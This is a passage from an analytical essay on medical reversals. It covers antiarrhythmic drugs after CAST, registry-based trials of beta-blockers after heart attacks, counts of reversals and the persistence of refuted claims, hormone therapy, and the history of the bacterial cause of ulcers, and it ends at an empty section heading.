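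*The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the researchers moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 someone remembered the old trial during a coffee break. Leading journals rejected the paper again, but a smaller one accepted it after the researchers put "publication bias" in the title. Hampton thinks in retrospect that the drug probably caused the extra deaths, but he accepts that nobody can know.

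Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* gives a harsher version, in which trials suggesting the drugs were lethal went unreported for commercial reasons. It cites the lorcainide trial here, but according to Hampton, the company's decision had nothing to do with his results, and he did try to publish them.

It is hard to say how much difference publishing the lorcainide result would have made. A 1983 review had found no evidence that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths. A 1988 review of 14 trials put the odds of early death about a third higher with treatment, although the margin of error ran from 2% lower to 95% higher. A 1989 review of eight hospital trials found a statistically significant increase in deaths. Iain Chalmers (2015), a founder of the Cochrane Collaboration, argues that these reviews showed the drugs were likely to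 be lethal even without the lorcainide result. That claim is a little strong for encainide and flecainide, since the 1988 and 1989 reviews were about lidocaine, an older drug. The reviews were still a good reason to stop assuming that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, and the lorcainide result, with nine deaths on a class IC drug against one without it, would have made that reason much stronger.

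### Estimates of the total deaths

CAST established that encainide and flecainide killed people like those in the trial, but the number they killed across the United States is much less certain. In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people during two years in which CAST was enrolling patients, or about 25,000 a year. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year at the peak, and says that this yearly toll exceeded the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. That number was more than 40,000, so the comparison implies a much higher toll than Moore's.

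Moore's total can be roughly checked against CAST, in which encainide and flecainide caused about five extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months. If all 200,000 Americans taking them had faced the same added risk, the two drugs would have killed about 12,000 people a year. But many of those patients had other rhythm problems and may never have had a heart attack, so the true figure was probably lower. Moore's total also depends on the assumption that older antiarrhythmic drugs were killing people, which CAST did not test.

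Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics and did not find them. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the two drugs peaked, and 103 in 1990. The researchers calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up clearly. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths when the new drugs arrived. But they also found that total sales of class I drugs did not grow in those years, so the new drugs were largely replacing older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the death rate, however many people class I drugs as a whole were killing.

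### How fast prescribing fell

In the United States, sales of encainide and flecainide fell by 75% after CAST. Sales of class I drugs as a whole fell by only 12% in 1990, after declining by 3% or 4% a year. Doctors quickly gave up the drugs that the trial had tested and mostly kept prescribing the older ones. CAST had not tested older drugs such as quinidine and procainamide, but no comparable trial had shown that they saved lives, and the case for giving them to heart attack survivors with extra beats rested on the theory that CAST had just undermined.

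American doctors still wrote 5.5 million outpatient prescriptions for class I drugs in 1995, and 2.4 million in 2000, according to *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. Not all of these prescriptions were mistakes, because doctors prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs most often for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. The Italian figures are more relevant because they cover only heart attack patients. The share of these patients who left hospital on an antiarrhythmic drug fell from 11.9% in 1984 and 1985 to 5.8% between 1991 and 1994, and doctors stopped prescribing them flecainide.

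Flecainide is still commonly used, with about 2.3 million American prescriptions in 2024 according to ClinCalc's *Antiarrhythmic Agents*. Some cardiologists now think the profession drew too broad a lesson from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle, without any relevant data. After CAST, researchers also kept people with these conditions out of trials of such drugs, which has made it harder to find out whether the broader warning is wrong.

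## Beta-blockers after a heart attack and the arrival of cheaper trials

Beta-blockers do little to suppress extra heartbeats, but they saved lives in large trials in the 1980s, and doctors then prescribed them to most heart attack survivors. Treatment of heart attacks has since improved so much that those results may no longer apply to patients whose hearts still pump well. Yet nobody began a large trial of long-term use in such patients until 2017. By then Swedish researchers had found a way to run trials for a small fraction of the usual cost.

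### Why the drugs became routine, and why doubt arose

Beta-blockers dampen adrenaline's effect on the heart, so it beats more slowly and needs less oxygen. In an American trial published in 1982, 7.2% of patients died on the beta-blocker propranolol and 9.8% on placebo. In a Norwegian trial of another beta-blocker, timolol, sudden cardiac deaths fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) describes how such results, and a late-1990s review that estimated a 23% reduction in deaths, led guidelines to recommend the drugs for life.

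Most of these trials took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery, first with clot-dissolving drugs and later with balloons and stents. Restoring blood flow quickly saves heart muscle, and a heart with less scar tissue is less likely to develop a fatal rhythm. Patients now also take statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs. Beta-blockers may therefore help patients less now than they did in those trials.

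Doctors judge the damage by the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. They count 50% or more as normal and 40% to 49% as mildly reduced. Below 40%, the case for beta-blockers remains strong. The doubt concerns patients at 40% or above who have no other reason to take the drugs, such as an irregular heartbeat or chest pain.

If routine beta-blocker treatment of these patients is an established error, it is unusual because the original trials were sound and the belief became false gradually, as other treatments improved. Nobody can therefore say exactly when the correction lag began. According to the French cardiologist FZores (2025), in *Bêtabloquants et infarctus du myocarde*, the 1999 review had already raised the question of what place beta-blockers would have once doctors could dissolve clots. The NHS's *Effect of long-term beta-blocker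 treatment following myocardial infarction* summarises later evidence from the records of 30,177 stable Danish patients, 82% of them on beta-blockers. Those not taking the drugs had heart attacks and died of cardiovascular causes at about the same rate as those who were. But doctors had chosen who took the drugs, so the study was a better reason to run a trial than to stop prescribing.

A new trial of beta-blockers was an unattractive investment. It had to be larger than the old ones because fewer patients now died after a heart attack, and no manufacturer stood to profit from showing that an old, cheap drug was unnecessary.

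### Trials inside a registry

In a conventional trial, the organisers pay people to find patients, fill in special forms, arrange extra visits and check hospital records. Much of this duplicates work that hospitals already do. Swedish heart clinics use each resident's personal number to enter patients in SWEDEHEART, a national registry launched in 2009. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that the data go straight to a central server, and that a link to the population register shows who has died.

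Researchers turn the registry into a trial by adding random assignment. When a doctor enters a new patient, the system helps determine whether the patient is suitable, and if the patient consents, the software assigns a treatment at random. Care then continues much as usual. Researchers collect the outcomes from the registry and, with the patient's signed consent, from other national records of hospital stays, prescriptions and causes of death.

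The first well-known trial of this kind, TASTE, tested whether doctors should suck the clot out of a blocked artery before widening it with a balloon. Smaller trials had suggested that this helped. TASTE enrolled 7,244 patients between July 2010 and March 2013. *On the levels of patient selection in registry-based randomized controlled trials* reports that the registry held only 4,712 other eligible patients, so the trial included about 60% of all eligible patients. Within 30 days, 2.8% of patients died with clot removal and 3.0% without it, a difference well within chance.

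Michael Lauer and Ralph D'Agostino (2013), in *The Randomized Registry Trial*, put the cost of TASTE at about $300,000, or roughly $50 a patient. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2020) estimated that a typical trial supporting approval of a new drug in the United States cost about $41,000 a patient, some 800 times as much. The comparison favors TASTE because Swedish taxpayers had already paid for the registry, and because makers of new drugs have to watch closely for unknown side effects and satisfy regulators. But TASTE would still be very cheap even after a large allowance for these differences.

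Cheap data could be worse, and a conventional trial of the same procedure offers a check. *Impact of thrombus aspiration during ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* describes this trial, TOTAL, which monitored its patients, had reviewers confirm each event and sent X-ray films to an independent laboratory. It enrolled more than 10,000 people and in 2015 also found no overall benefit. However, it found more strokes after clot removal (0.7% against 0.3% within 30 days), which TASTE had not. The difference between the trials could be due to chance, or routine records could have missed some strokes. A registry trial is most trustworthy when its main outcome is something registries record reliably, such as death.

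### RECOVERY

The British RECOVERY trial used the same cost-saving approach for COVID-19. Researchers at Oxford drew up the plan in March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Hospital staff filled in a short online form, and the computer assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Staff completed one more form when the patient died, left hospital or reached 28 days in the trial, and national health records supplied further details. The trial compared every drug with the same usual-care group, so it needed fewer patients than separate trials would have. By early June, more than 11,000 people in about 175 hospitals had joined.

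Many doctors were then giving patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. On 5 June, eleven weeks after the first patient enrolled, the investigators announced that it did not work. In the full results, 27.0% of 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 on usual care. On 16 June, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The National Health Service adopted it the same day. Dexamethasone cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% overall, and from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators.

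The simple design only partly explains this speed. About a quarter of the patients died within four weeks, so the dexamethasone comparison had almost 1,600 deaths to analyse after three months. Consensus also helped the trial, because Britain's chief medical officers wrote to doctors on 1 April urging them to enrol patients and not to use unproven drugs outside trials, roughly the opposite of what American surgeons had heard about mastectomy in the 1960s.

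### The beta-blocker trials

REDUCE-AMI tested beta-blockers mainly through the SWEDEHEART registry. According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, the trial started in September 2017 at 38 hospitals in Sweden, six in New Zealand and one in Estonia. Doctors enrolled patients with a normal ejection fraction within a week of a heart attack and randomly assigned them to take a beta-blocker or not, with no placebo. The trial was to continue until 379 patients had died or had another heart attack.

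Three other teams tested the drugs in patients with ejection fractions of about 40% or higher. In the table, a relative rate below 1 means fewer events with beta-blockers.

| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | Relative rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITAL-RCT (Japan, 2018) | about 800 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, hospital stay for heart failure or threatened heart attack | 0.75 (0.47 to 1.16) |
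| REDUCE-AMI (mainly Sweden, 2024) | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT (Spain and Italy, 2025) | 8,438 | above 40% | Death, heart attack, hospital stay for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (Norway and Denmark, 2025) | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery procedure, dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |

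The Japanese trial's result was compatible with beta-blockers halving the risk, so Cosentino and colleagues read too much into it when they treat it as the first modern evidence against routine use. REDUCE-AMI was much more informative. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* reports that 199 of 2,508 patients on the drugs died or had another heart attack, compared with 208 of 2,512 without them. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 25% reduction in risk, so it could have missed a somewhat smaller benefit.

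BETAMI-DANBLOCK then found a benefit, but REBOOT, presented at the same congress, found none. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes much of the disagreement to the longer list of events that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted. This can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit came mostly from fewer heart attacks (5.0% with beta-blockers and 6.7% without), which REBOOT also counted. Beta-blockers did not clearly prevent deaths in BETAMI-DANBLOCK, where 4.2% of patients died with them and 4.4% without. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β* (2026) reports these figures but opens by associating the drugs with lower mortality.

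The mix of patients probably mattered more. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK the benefit was larger in people with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, so researchers pooled individual records from all these trials and analysed the two groups separately. *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) covered 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died, had a heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the others. There were 335 deaths with the drugs and 326 without. The margin of error ran from 11% fewer deaths with the drugs to 21% more, so the 23% reduction found in the old trials is very unlikely to hold for these patients.

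A small benefit is still possible. Heart attacks were 11% less common with beta-blockers, with a margin of error from 23% fewer to 3% more. In each trial, between 11% and 18% of patients had switched groups by the 6- or 12-month check, which would tend to hide a real effect. Kristensen and colleagues wrote their analysis plan after they knew the individual trials' results, but finalized it before pooling the data.

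*β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) reported a different result for the 1,885 patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. Beta-blockers reduced the same set of events by 25% (95% confidence interval 3% to 42%), though the group was small. The boundary at 50% comes from how the trials sorted patients, so the benefit presumably fades gradually as ejection fraction rises.

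Other trials have tested whether people already taking the drugs can safely stop. ABYSS did not show that stopping was safe. Over about three years, patients who stopped had 16% more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular hospital stays. Korean researchers reached the opposite conclusion in SMART-DECISION, which compared deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure in stable patients who had taken the drugs for at least a year. The American College of Cardiology's *Stopping Beta-Blockers After Heart Attack is Safe for Low-Risk Patients* (2026) reports that stopping was no worse than continuing, within the margin set in advance. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that stopping looked worse in ABYSS partly because doctors who knew that a patient had stopped may have been more willing to admit them to hospital.

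### Guidelines in 2026

The main guidelines on heart attacks do not yet reflect these results. The European guideline, published in 2023 before any of the large trials reported, advises doctors to consider beta-blockers for patients with an ejection fraction above 40%. The American guideline, published in 2025 after REDUCE-AMI but before REBOOT, gives its strongest recommendation to starting them in all patients who can safely take them. Separate American advice on long-term heart disease is to reconsider the drugs after a year if the heart pumps normally.

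Europe's 2026 heart failure guideline recommends beta-blockers for people with early heart disease and an ejection fraction below 50%, even before symptoms of heart failure appear, according to a summary by Guideline Central (2026). Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should now drop routine use above that level. He helped lead REDUCE-AMI, so he is hardly neutral, but the pooled data support him.

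### Whether cheaper trials shortened the lag

Valentín Fuster heads CNIC, the Spanish research centre that sponsored REBOOT. He has said both that the practice went unquestioned for decades and that researchers had suspected the truth for years. Both statements can be true if only a minority of researchers had suspicions and few people acted on them.

The dates suggest that cardiologists had to doubt beta-blockers before they would test them again. SWEDEHEART was running by 2009, and TASTE had shown by 2013 that the registry could be used to study survival cheaply, but REDUCE-AMI did not start until 2017. Within about fifteen months of that start, researchers in Spain, Italy, Norway and Denmark had also begun trials. REBOOT was a simple trial, but its organisers recruited patients at 109 hospitals without a registry like Sweden's. Because so many teams started at nearly the same time, spreading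 doubt among cardiologists seems a better explanation than a fall in costs that benefited only some of them.

Once enough cardiologists had doubts, the low cost of trials probably saved time. Researchers themselves initiated all five trials in the pooled analysis, and public bodies and charities paid for much of the work. At $41,000 a patient, REDUCE-AMI alone would have cost more than $200 million, and it is unlikely that anyone would have paid that to find out whether an old drug was unnecessary.

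Using the registry did not shorten the wait for patients' outcomes, though, and REDUCE-AMI still took more than six years to produce a result. Lower costs also did not guarantee enough volunteers. DANBLOCK enrolled its first patient in December 2018, but according to MedPath, both recruitment and the number of events fell short of expectations, partly because of COVID-19. Its organisers eventually combined their data with BETAMI's.

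## How often medicine reverses itself and how long refuted claims last

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how often medicine accepts a treatment that doesn't work and how long it usually takes to give one up. The cases of radical mastectomy, the heart-rhythm drugs and beta-blockers can't show either, because historians and doctors wrote about them for their striking stories.

### Counts of reversals

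The largest count is by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, whose list includes the stockings for stroke patients. They checked every original article in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. These 7,036 articles included 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,644 tested an established practice rather than one used only in research. Of those 1,644 trials, 415 were apparent reversals, and the rest had positive or inconclusive results. They then searched for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, and dropped 19 practices that a review supported. The remaining 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested an established practice.

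Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109 (28%). The researchers found no review for the other 78 (20%). A review counted only if it included the trial in question, so the same patients could be counted as evidence twice, which makes the confirmations weaker than they seem.

Heart disease accounted for 20% of the reversals, preventive medicine and public health for 12%, and critical care for 11%. A third of the reversals concerned medicines and a fifth procedures. Cardiologists may run more trials than other doctors, so these figures don't show that they make more mistakes.

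Governments, charities and other non-industry sources alone paid for 64% of the reversal trials, and industry alone paid for 9%. Most of the rest had mixed funding, a category that included trials in which a company merely supplied the drug. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* compares these figures with those from a public registry, in which industry funded between 35% and 49% of trials. The comparison is crude, since many registered trials test new products that companies need to get approved. But it is consistent with the beta-blocker case, in which no manufacturer had a reason to find out whether an old drug still worked.

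The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a reversal. A trial could qualify merely because it failed to show a statistically significant benefit, and some of the trials were very small. The entry on the sleeping pill zopiclone cites a trial in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo. A trial that small has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the drug can move someone from the worst-sleeping sixth of patients to the average. It would probably have missed a more modest benefit.

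Herrera-Perez and colleagues also defined "established" loosely. The journal's referees asked whether some of the practices had ever been widely used. The team replied that it had required either a guideline or proof of use outside research, and conceded that use might range from occasional to nearly universal. Most specialists may never have accepted some of these practices, in which case their reversals are not established errors in the sense used here. Checking how widely doctors used each practice would have meant searching medical records, and the project had already taken 7,000 hours of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

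Vinay Prasad, who also worked on that count, had led an earlier one, *A decade of reversal* (2013), which covers the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

| | *A decade of reversal* | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 |
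| Of these, tests of an established practice | 363 (27%) | 1,644 (54%) |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 |
| Reversals as a share of tests of established practice | 40% | 24% |
| Reversals as a share of all the studies | 11% | 13% |

Nearly the same share of published studies were reversals in both counts. The share of tests of established practice that ended in reversal differed, mainly because twice as large a share of trials in the later count were classed as such tests. The 40% figure is therefore not a fixed rate for medicine. The journals may have differed in how many new treatments they covered, or the researchers may have defined established practice differently.

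The 40% figure covers only practices that someone chose to test and that a leading journal then wrote about, so it doesn't measure how much of all medical practice is wrong. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, researchers test 100 of them, and 40 fail. The share of all practices that are useless could then be anywhere from 4%, if every untested practice works, to 94%, if none do. People have nevertheless applied the figure to medicine as a whole. For example, Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective.

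It is unclear whether the selection makes the figure too high or too low. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors may prefer a surprising result, so tested practices could be worse than average. But the practices doctors trust most may go untested for decades, as radical mastectomy did in the United States.

Many medical practices are tested only once. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a survey of 158 intensive-care practices tested in trials. Researchers had tried to reproduce the result for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those cases the new result was inconsistent with the original.

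Even famous studies often go unchecked. *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong* (Goldacre, 2017) describes John Ioannidis's review of 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 had found that a treatment worked. Later research had confirmed only about half of those findings and contradicted seven of the studies. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a higher success rate among more recent studies, which may mean that medical research has improved. But only 24 of its 89 studies had a replication good enough to use.

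### Refuted claims in the journals

*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) tracks the claim that vitamin E prevents heart disease to find out how long a claim survives after a good trial contradicts it. In 1993 two observational studies reported 37% fewer heart problems among men who took vitamin E and 41% fewer among women. A randomised trial of about 2,000 patients seemed to support the claim in 1996. In 2000 a much larger trial, HOPE, found 5% more cardiovascular events with vitamin E, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 16% more. This ruled out anything like the benefit reported in the earlier studies.

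The researchers read samples of articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies. In 1997, before HOPE, 77% favoured vitamin E and 2% opposed it. In 2001, 57% were favourable and 14% opposed. In 2005, 50% were still favourable and 34% opposed. Articles were much less likely to be favourable if they also cited HOPE, or if they appeared in general medical journals rather than specialist ones.

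These percentages overstate how well the claim survived, because citations of the studies were also falling. By 2006, the studies received only a fifth as many citations as at their peak, while other articles from the same journal and year still received more than half as many as in 1997. If half of the remaining citations were favourable, as in 2005, the number of favourable citations had fallen by almost 90%. People who still cite an old study are also more likely to believe it, so Tatsioni and colleagues looked separately at 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE. Only six favoured vitamin E, though another 11 took neither side.

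The same researchers examined beta-carotene, which an influential 1981 review had proposed as a way to prevent cancer. Three large trials tested it in the mid-1990s. Two found more lung cancer among people who took it, and the third found no effect on cancer. A decade later, 10 of 16 articles citing the 1981 review were still favourable to the claim. Nine of the 10 mentioned none of the contradicting trials, and seven of those nine were laboratory studies of animals or human tissue. Sixteen articles is a small sample, but by then no guideline recommended the supplement, and the claim was used mostly as a reason for laboratory work.

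Researchers have studied the same question in psychology and economics by comparing citations before and after someone repeats a study and fails to get its result. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 such papers. On average, their citations were 14% lower than earlier trends would have predicted, and the gap widened with time. In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) matched 204 studies that others had repeated with similar papers and found no drop in citations after a negative result. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) examined critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other economists hardly cited the comments and went on citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found a serious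 problem.

One much-discussed analysis made the doubtful claim that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations than papers that succeed. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reanalyzed the same data using a model that let citation rates change as papers age. Depending on the field, it found either no relationship between replication and citations or a small citation advantage for papers that replicate.

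Still, researchers seem to change their minds less than they should. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a failed replication in a large psychology project should have lowered the typical probability that a claim was true from 56% to 6%. A 14% drop in citations is small by comparison. But citations are an imperfect measure of belief. Researchers also cite a paper for its methods or to criticise it, so approving citations probably fell by more than 14%.

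The economists have a better excuse. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the original authors and their critics, the two sides often disagreed about whether the original finding still stood. A failed replication like this is not a decisive test, because informed people can still disagree about the finding. Retraction, where a journal formally withdraws a paper, leaves much less room for disagreement. *Self-correction in science* reports that it cuts a paper's citations by more than half.

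### Refuted treatments in practice

Medical practice can change much faster or much more slowly than citations do. American doctors quickly gave up encainide and flecainide, while Dutch surgeons took almost two decades to give up some back operations. Even clear evidence of harm does not always change practice quickly. Large trials found that albumin, a blood protein given as a fluid in hospitals, did not help most patients and harmed those with brain injuries. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that doctors have continued to prescribe it, sometimes even to patients with brain injuries.

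Efforts to get doctors to abandon discouraged treatments faster have had modest results. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled 20 trials in which family doctors received training and regular reports on their own prescribing. The odds that a patient would get the discouraged treatment fell by 27%. If half of patients had been getting it, the share would fall to about 42%. Results varied so much between trials that the same programme might achieve nothing in a new place.

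### Hormone therapy

The treatment of menopause shows that doctors can quickly drop a practice after one convincing trial, and that the correction can itself be questioned later. According to Herrera-Perez and colleagues, doctors began giving women oestrogen in the 1940s to delay the effects of ageing. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors then added a second hormone, a progestin, to counter that risk, and by the 1990s hormones were among the most commonly prescribed medicines.

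By then many doctors also expected hormones to prevent disease. In observational studies, women who took them had a third to a half less heart disease than women who did not. In the most-cited study of hormones and dementia, from 1996, their risk of Alzheimer's disease was 60% lower. But women who took hormones tended to be healthier, wealthier and more attentive to their health, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for these differences. HERS, the first large trial to test the effect on heart disease, reported its results in 1998. It followed 2,763 women who already had heart disease and found no overall benefit.

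The Women's Health Initiative, paid for by the US government, tested whether hormones prevent heart disease in women who were mostly free of it. It randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either oestrogen with a progestin or a placebo. The trial cost about $260 million. The investigators planned to follow the women for eight and a half years but stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of just over five. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more breast cancers than among women on placebo. There were also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer broken hips.

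No doctor could have noticed such small differences in her own patients. The trial was decisive because, at least for women like those who took part, it ruled out the large protection against heart disease that the observational studies had suggested.

American doctors had been writing about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year, and within a year of the announcement the annual rate fell to about 57 million. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* lists several studies of this fall. One found that prescribing dropped more after this trial than after HERS, and another that drug companies also sharply cut their spending on promotion. In a third, it was unclear whether doctors or their patients had decided to stop. Many women had read about the trial in the news, so the correction did not have to wait for doctors to agree on it.

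Some researchers objected that the trial had tested the wrong women. Their average age was 63, and only about a third were in their fifties, whereas most women who want hormones are around 50 and want them for hot flushes. These researchers argued that oestrogen might protect healthy arteries but harm diseased ones. A similar argument had already been made about dementia. A companion trial had found no protection in older women in 2004, yet 62% of articles citing the 1996 dementia study in 2006 were still favourable. Tatsioni and colleagues collected the reasons given in these articles, which included the women's age, the type of oestrogen, the dose and the progestin. They thought some of these objections might be valid, but that such a long list looked like a belief "defended at all cost".

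Later evidence gave the objection about age some support. In 2007 the investigators combined their trial with a second one, which had randomly assigned 10,739 women without a womb to oestrogen alone or a placebo. Heart disease was 24% less common with hormones among women less than ten years past menopause, and 28% more common among those at least twenty years past it. However, the margin of error for the first group ran from 50% less to 16% more, and the investigators had not designed either trial to compare women by time since menopause. A later trial of 643 women, called ELITE, found that oestrogen slowed the thickening of a neck artery when women started within six years of menopause, but not when they started after ten. That supports the theory, but artery thickness is only a proxy for heart disease, and the heart-rhythm drugs had also improved a proxy measure without preventing deaths.

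Nobody has run a decisive trial in younger women, which would have to be very large because so few of them get heart disease. Suppose that 2% of women in their fifties would develop it within ten years, and hormones would reduce this to 1.5%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 10,800 women in each arm, more in total than the trial that stopped in 2002, and would have to follow them for twice as long.

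From 2003, American labels for oestrogen products carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would have most of this warning removed. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. There was a good case for some of the change. The old warning covered low-dose vaginal creams, which the trials had never tested and which put very little oestrogen into the blood. It may also have discouraged younger women from using an effective treatment for hot flushes.

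But the agency also said that starting hormones soon after menopause greatly reduces heart disease and dementia. Those claims rest mainly on observational studies, the same kind of evidence that had misled doctors in the 1990s, and the randomised evidence for younger women is still too limited to confirm them.

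## The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

American doctors quickly cut back on hormone therapy after one large trial, but they took much longer to change how they treated peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum (the first part of the intestine). For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and trials later showed that antibiotics can usually cure them permanently. An American expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century, but hardly anyone before Warren and Marshall had tested whether they caused ulcers.

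### Why researchers dropped the idea

In 1940 two American researchers, Stone Freedberg and L. E. Barron, reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of some ulcer patients. Their small study gave no evidence that the bacteria were harmful. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American specialist in the digestive system, examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria. About four-fifths of them had digestive complaints, and more than half of the whole group probably carried the bacterium that Warren and Marshall later identified.

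Palmer probably missed the bacteria because of his stain, the dye that makes structures visible under a microscope. According to Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, he used haematoxylin and eosin, which is excellent for showing tissue structure but doubtful for finding spiral bacteria. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which shows the bacteria well. Freedberg and Barron had already warned against Palmer's stain in a paper that he cited.

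The usual account blames Palmer for a delay of nearly thirty years. In this version, researchers were still studying both acid and bacteria in the early 1950s, and they gave up on bacteria because Palmer, a leading specialist, had published a large study. Philosophers liked the story because every scientist in it behaves reasonably but the field still goes wrong. Kevin Zollman used it to illustrate a formal model of how scientists share results.

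Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether any bacterial research was still under way for Palmer to stop. They searched PubMed, a large database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 labelled as covering the causes of peptic ulcers. They found 184 articles and obtained 162 usable ones. They searched the full text of the usable articles for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are a type of spiral bacterium) and read each matching passage to see whether it was about the cause of ulcers.

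Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. One, a British study from 1946, took the idea seriously, while the other three just listed bacteria among many possible factors. The word "acid", or a word built on it, appeared in 145 papers. So the bacterial hypothesis was getting little attention when Palmer published, and a broader search of PubMed gives no sign that he changed this. Of the 2,579 articles on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, ten matched a search for words beginning with "bacter", and most of those ten were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. From 1954 to 1964, 13 of 3,251 articles matched, which is about 0.4%, the same share as in the earlier period.

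The analysis covers only articles in English, mostly American ones, and PubMed holds few articles of any kind from 1943 and 1944. Software had assigned the subject labels to 80 of the articles without human checking, so the subject search may have missed some papers about bacteria. The word search would also have missed any paper that used only the terms "infection" or "streptococci". Radomski and colleagues could not count how often other researchers cited Palmer, because citation records from the period are too sparse. The searches could have missed a few more papers, but are unlikely to have missed an active field. Palmer may still have discouraged someone from reviving the idea.

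The hypothesis seems to have faded for several reasons before 1954. Its early supporters chose the wrong bacteria. F. B. Turck blamed a common gut bacterium in 1907, and Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci a few years later, but other researchers could not reproduce their results. Rosenow also thought that the bacteria lived around the mouth and reached the stomach through the blood, so he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Doctors came to see that this surgery was dangerous and that people could stay healthy with such infections.

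Research on acid meanwhile led to treatments. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced an operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Stress also became a popular explanation during the Second World War, when ulcers became more common among soldiers. A few researchers kept finding bacteria in the stomach but assumed they had got there by accident or had moved in after the ulcer formed.

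### Whether anyone should have pursued it

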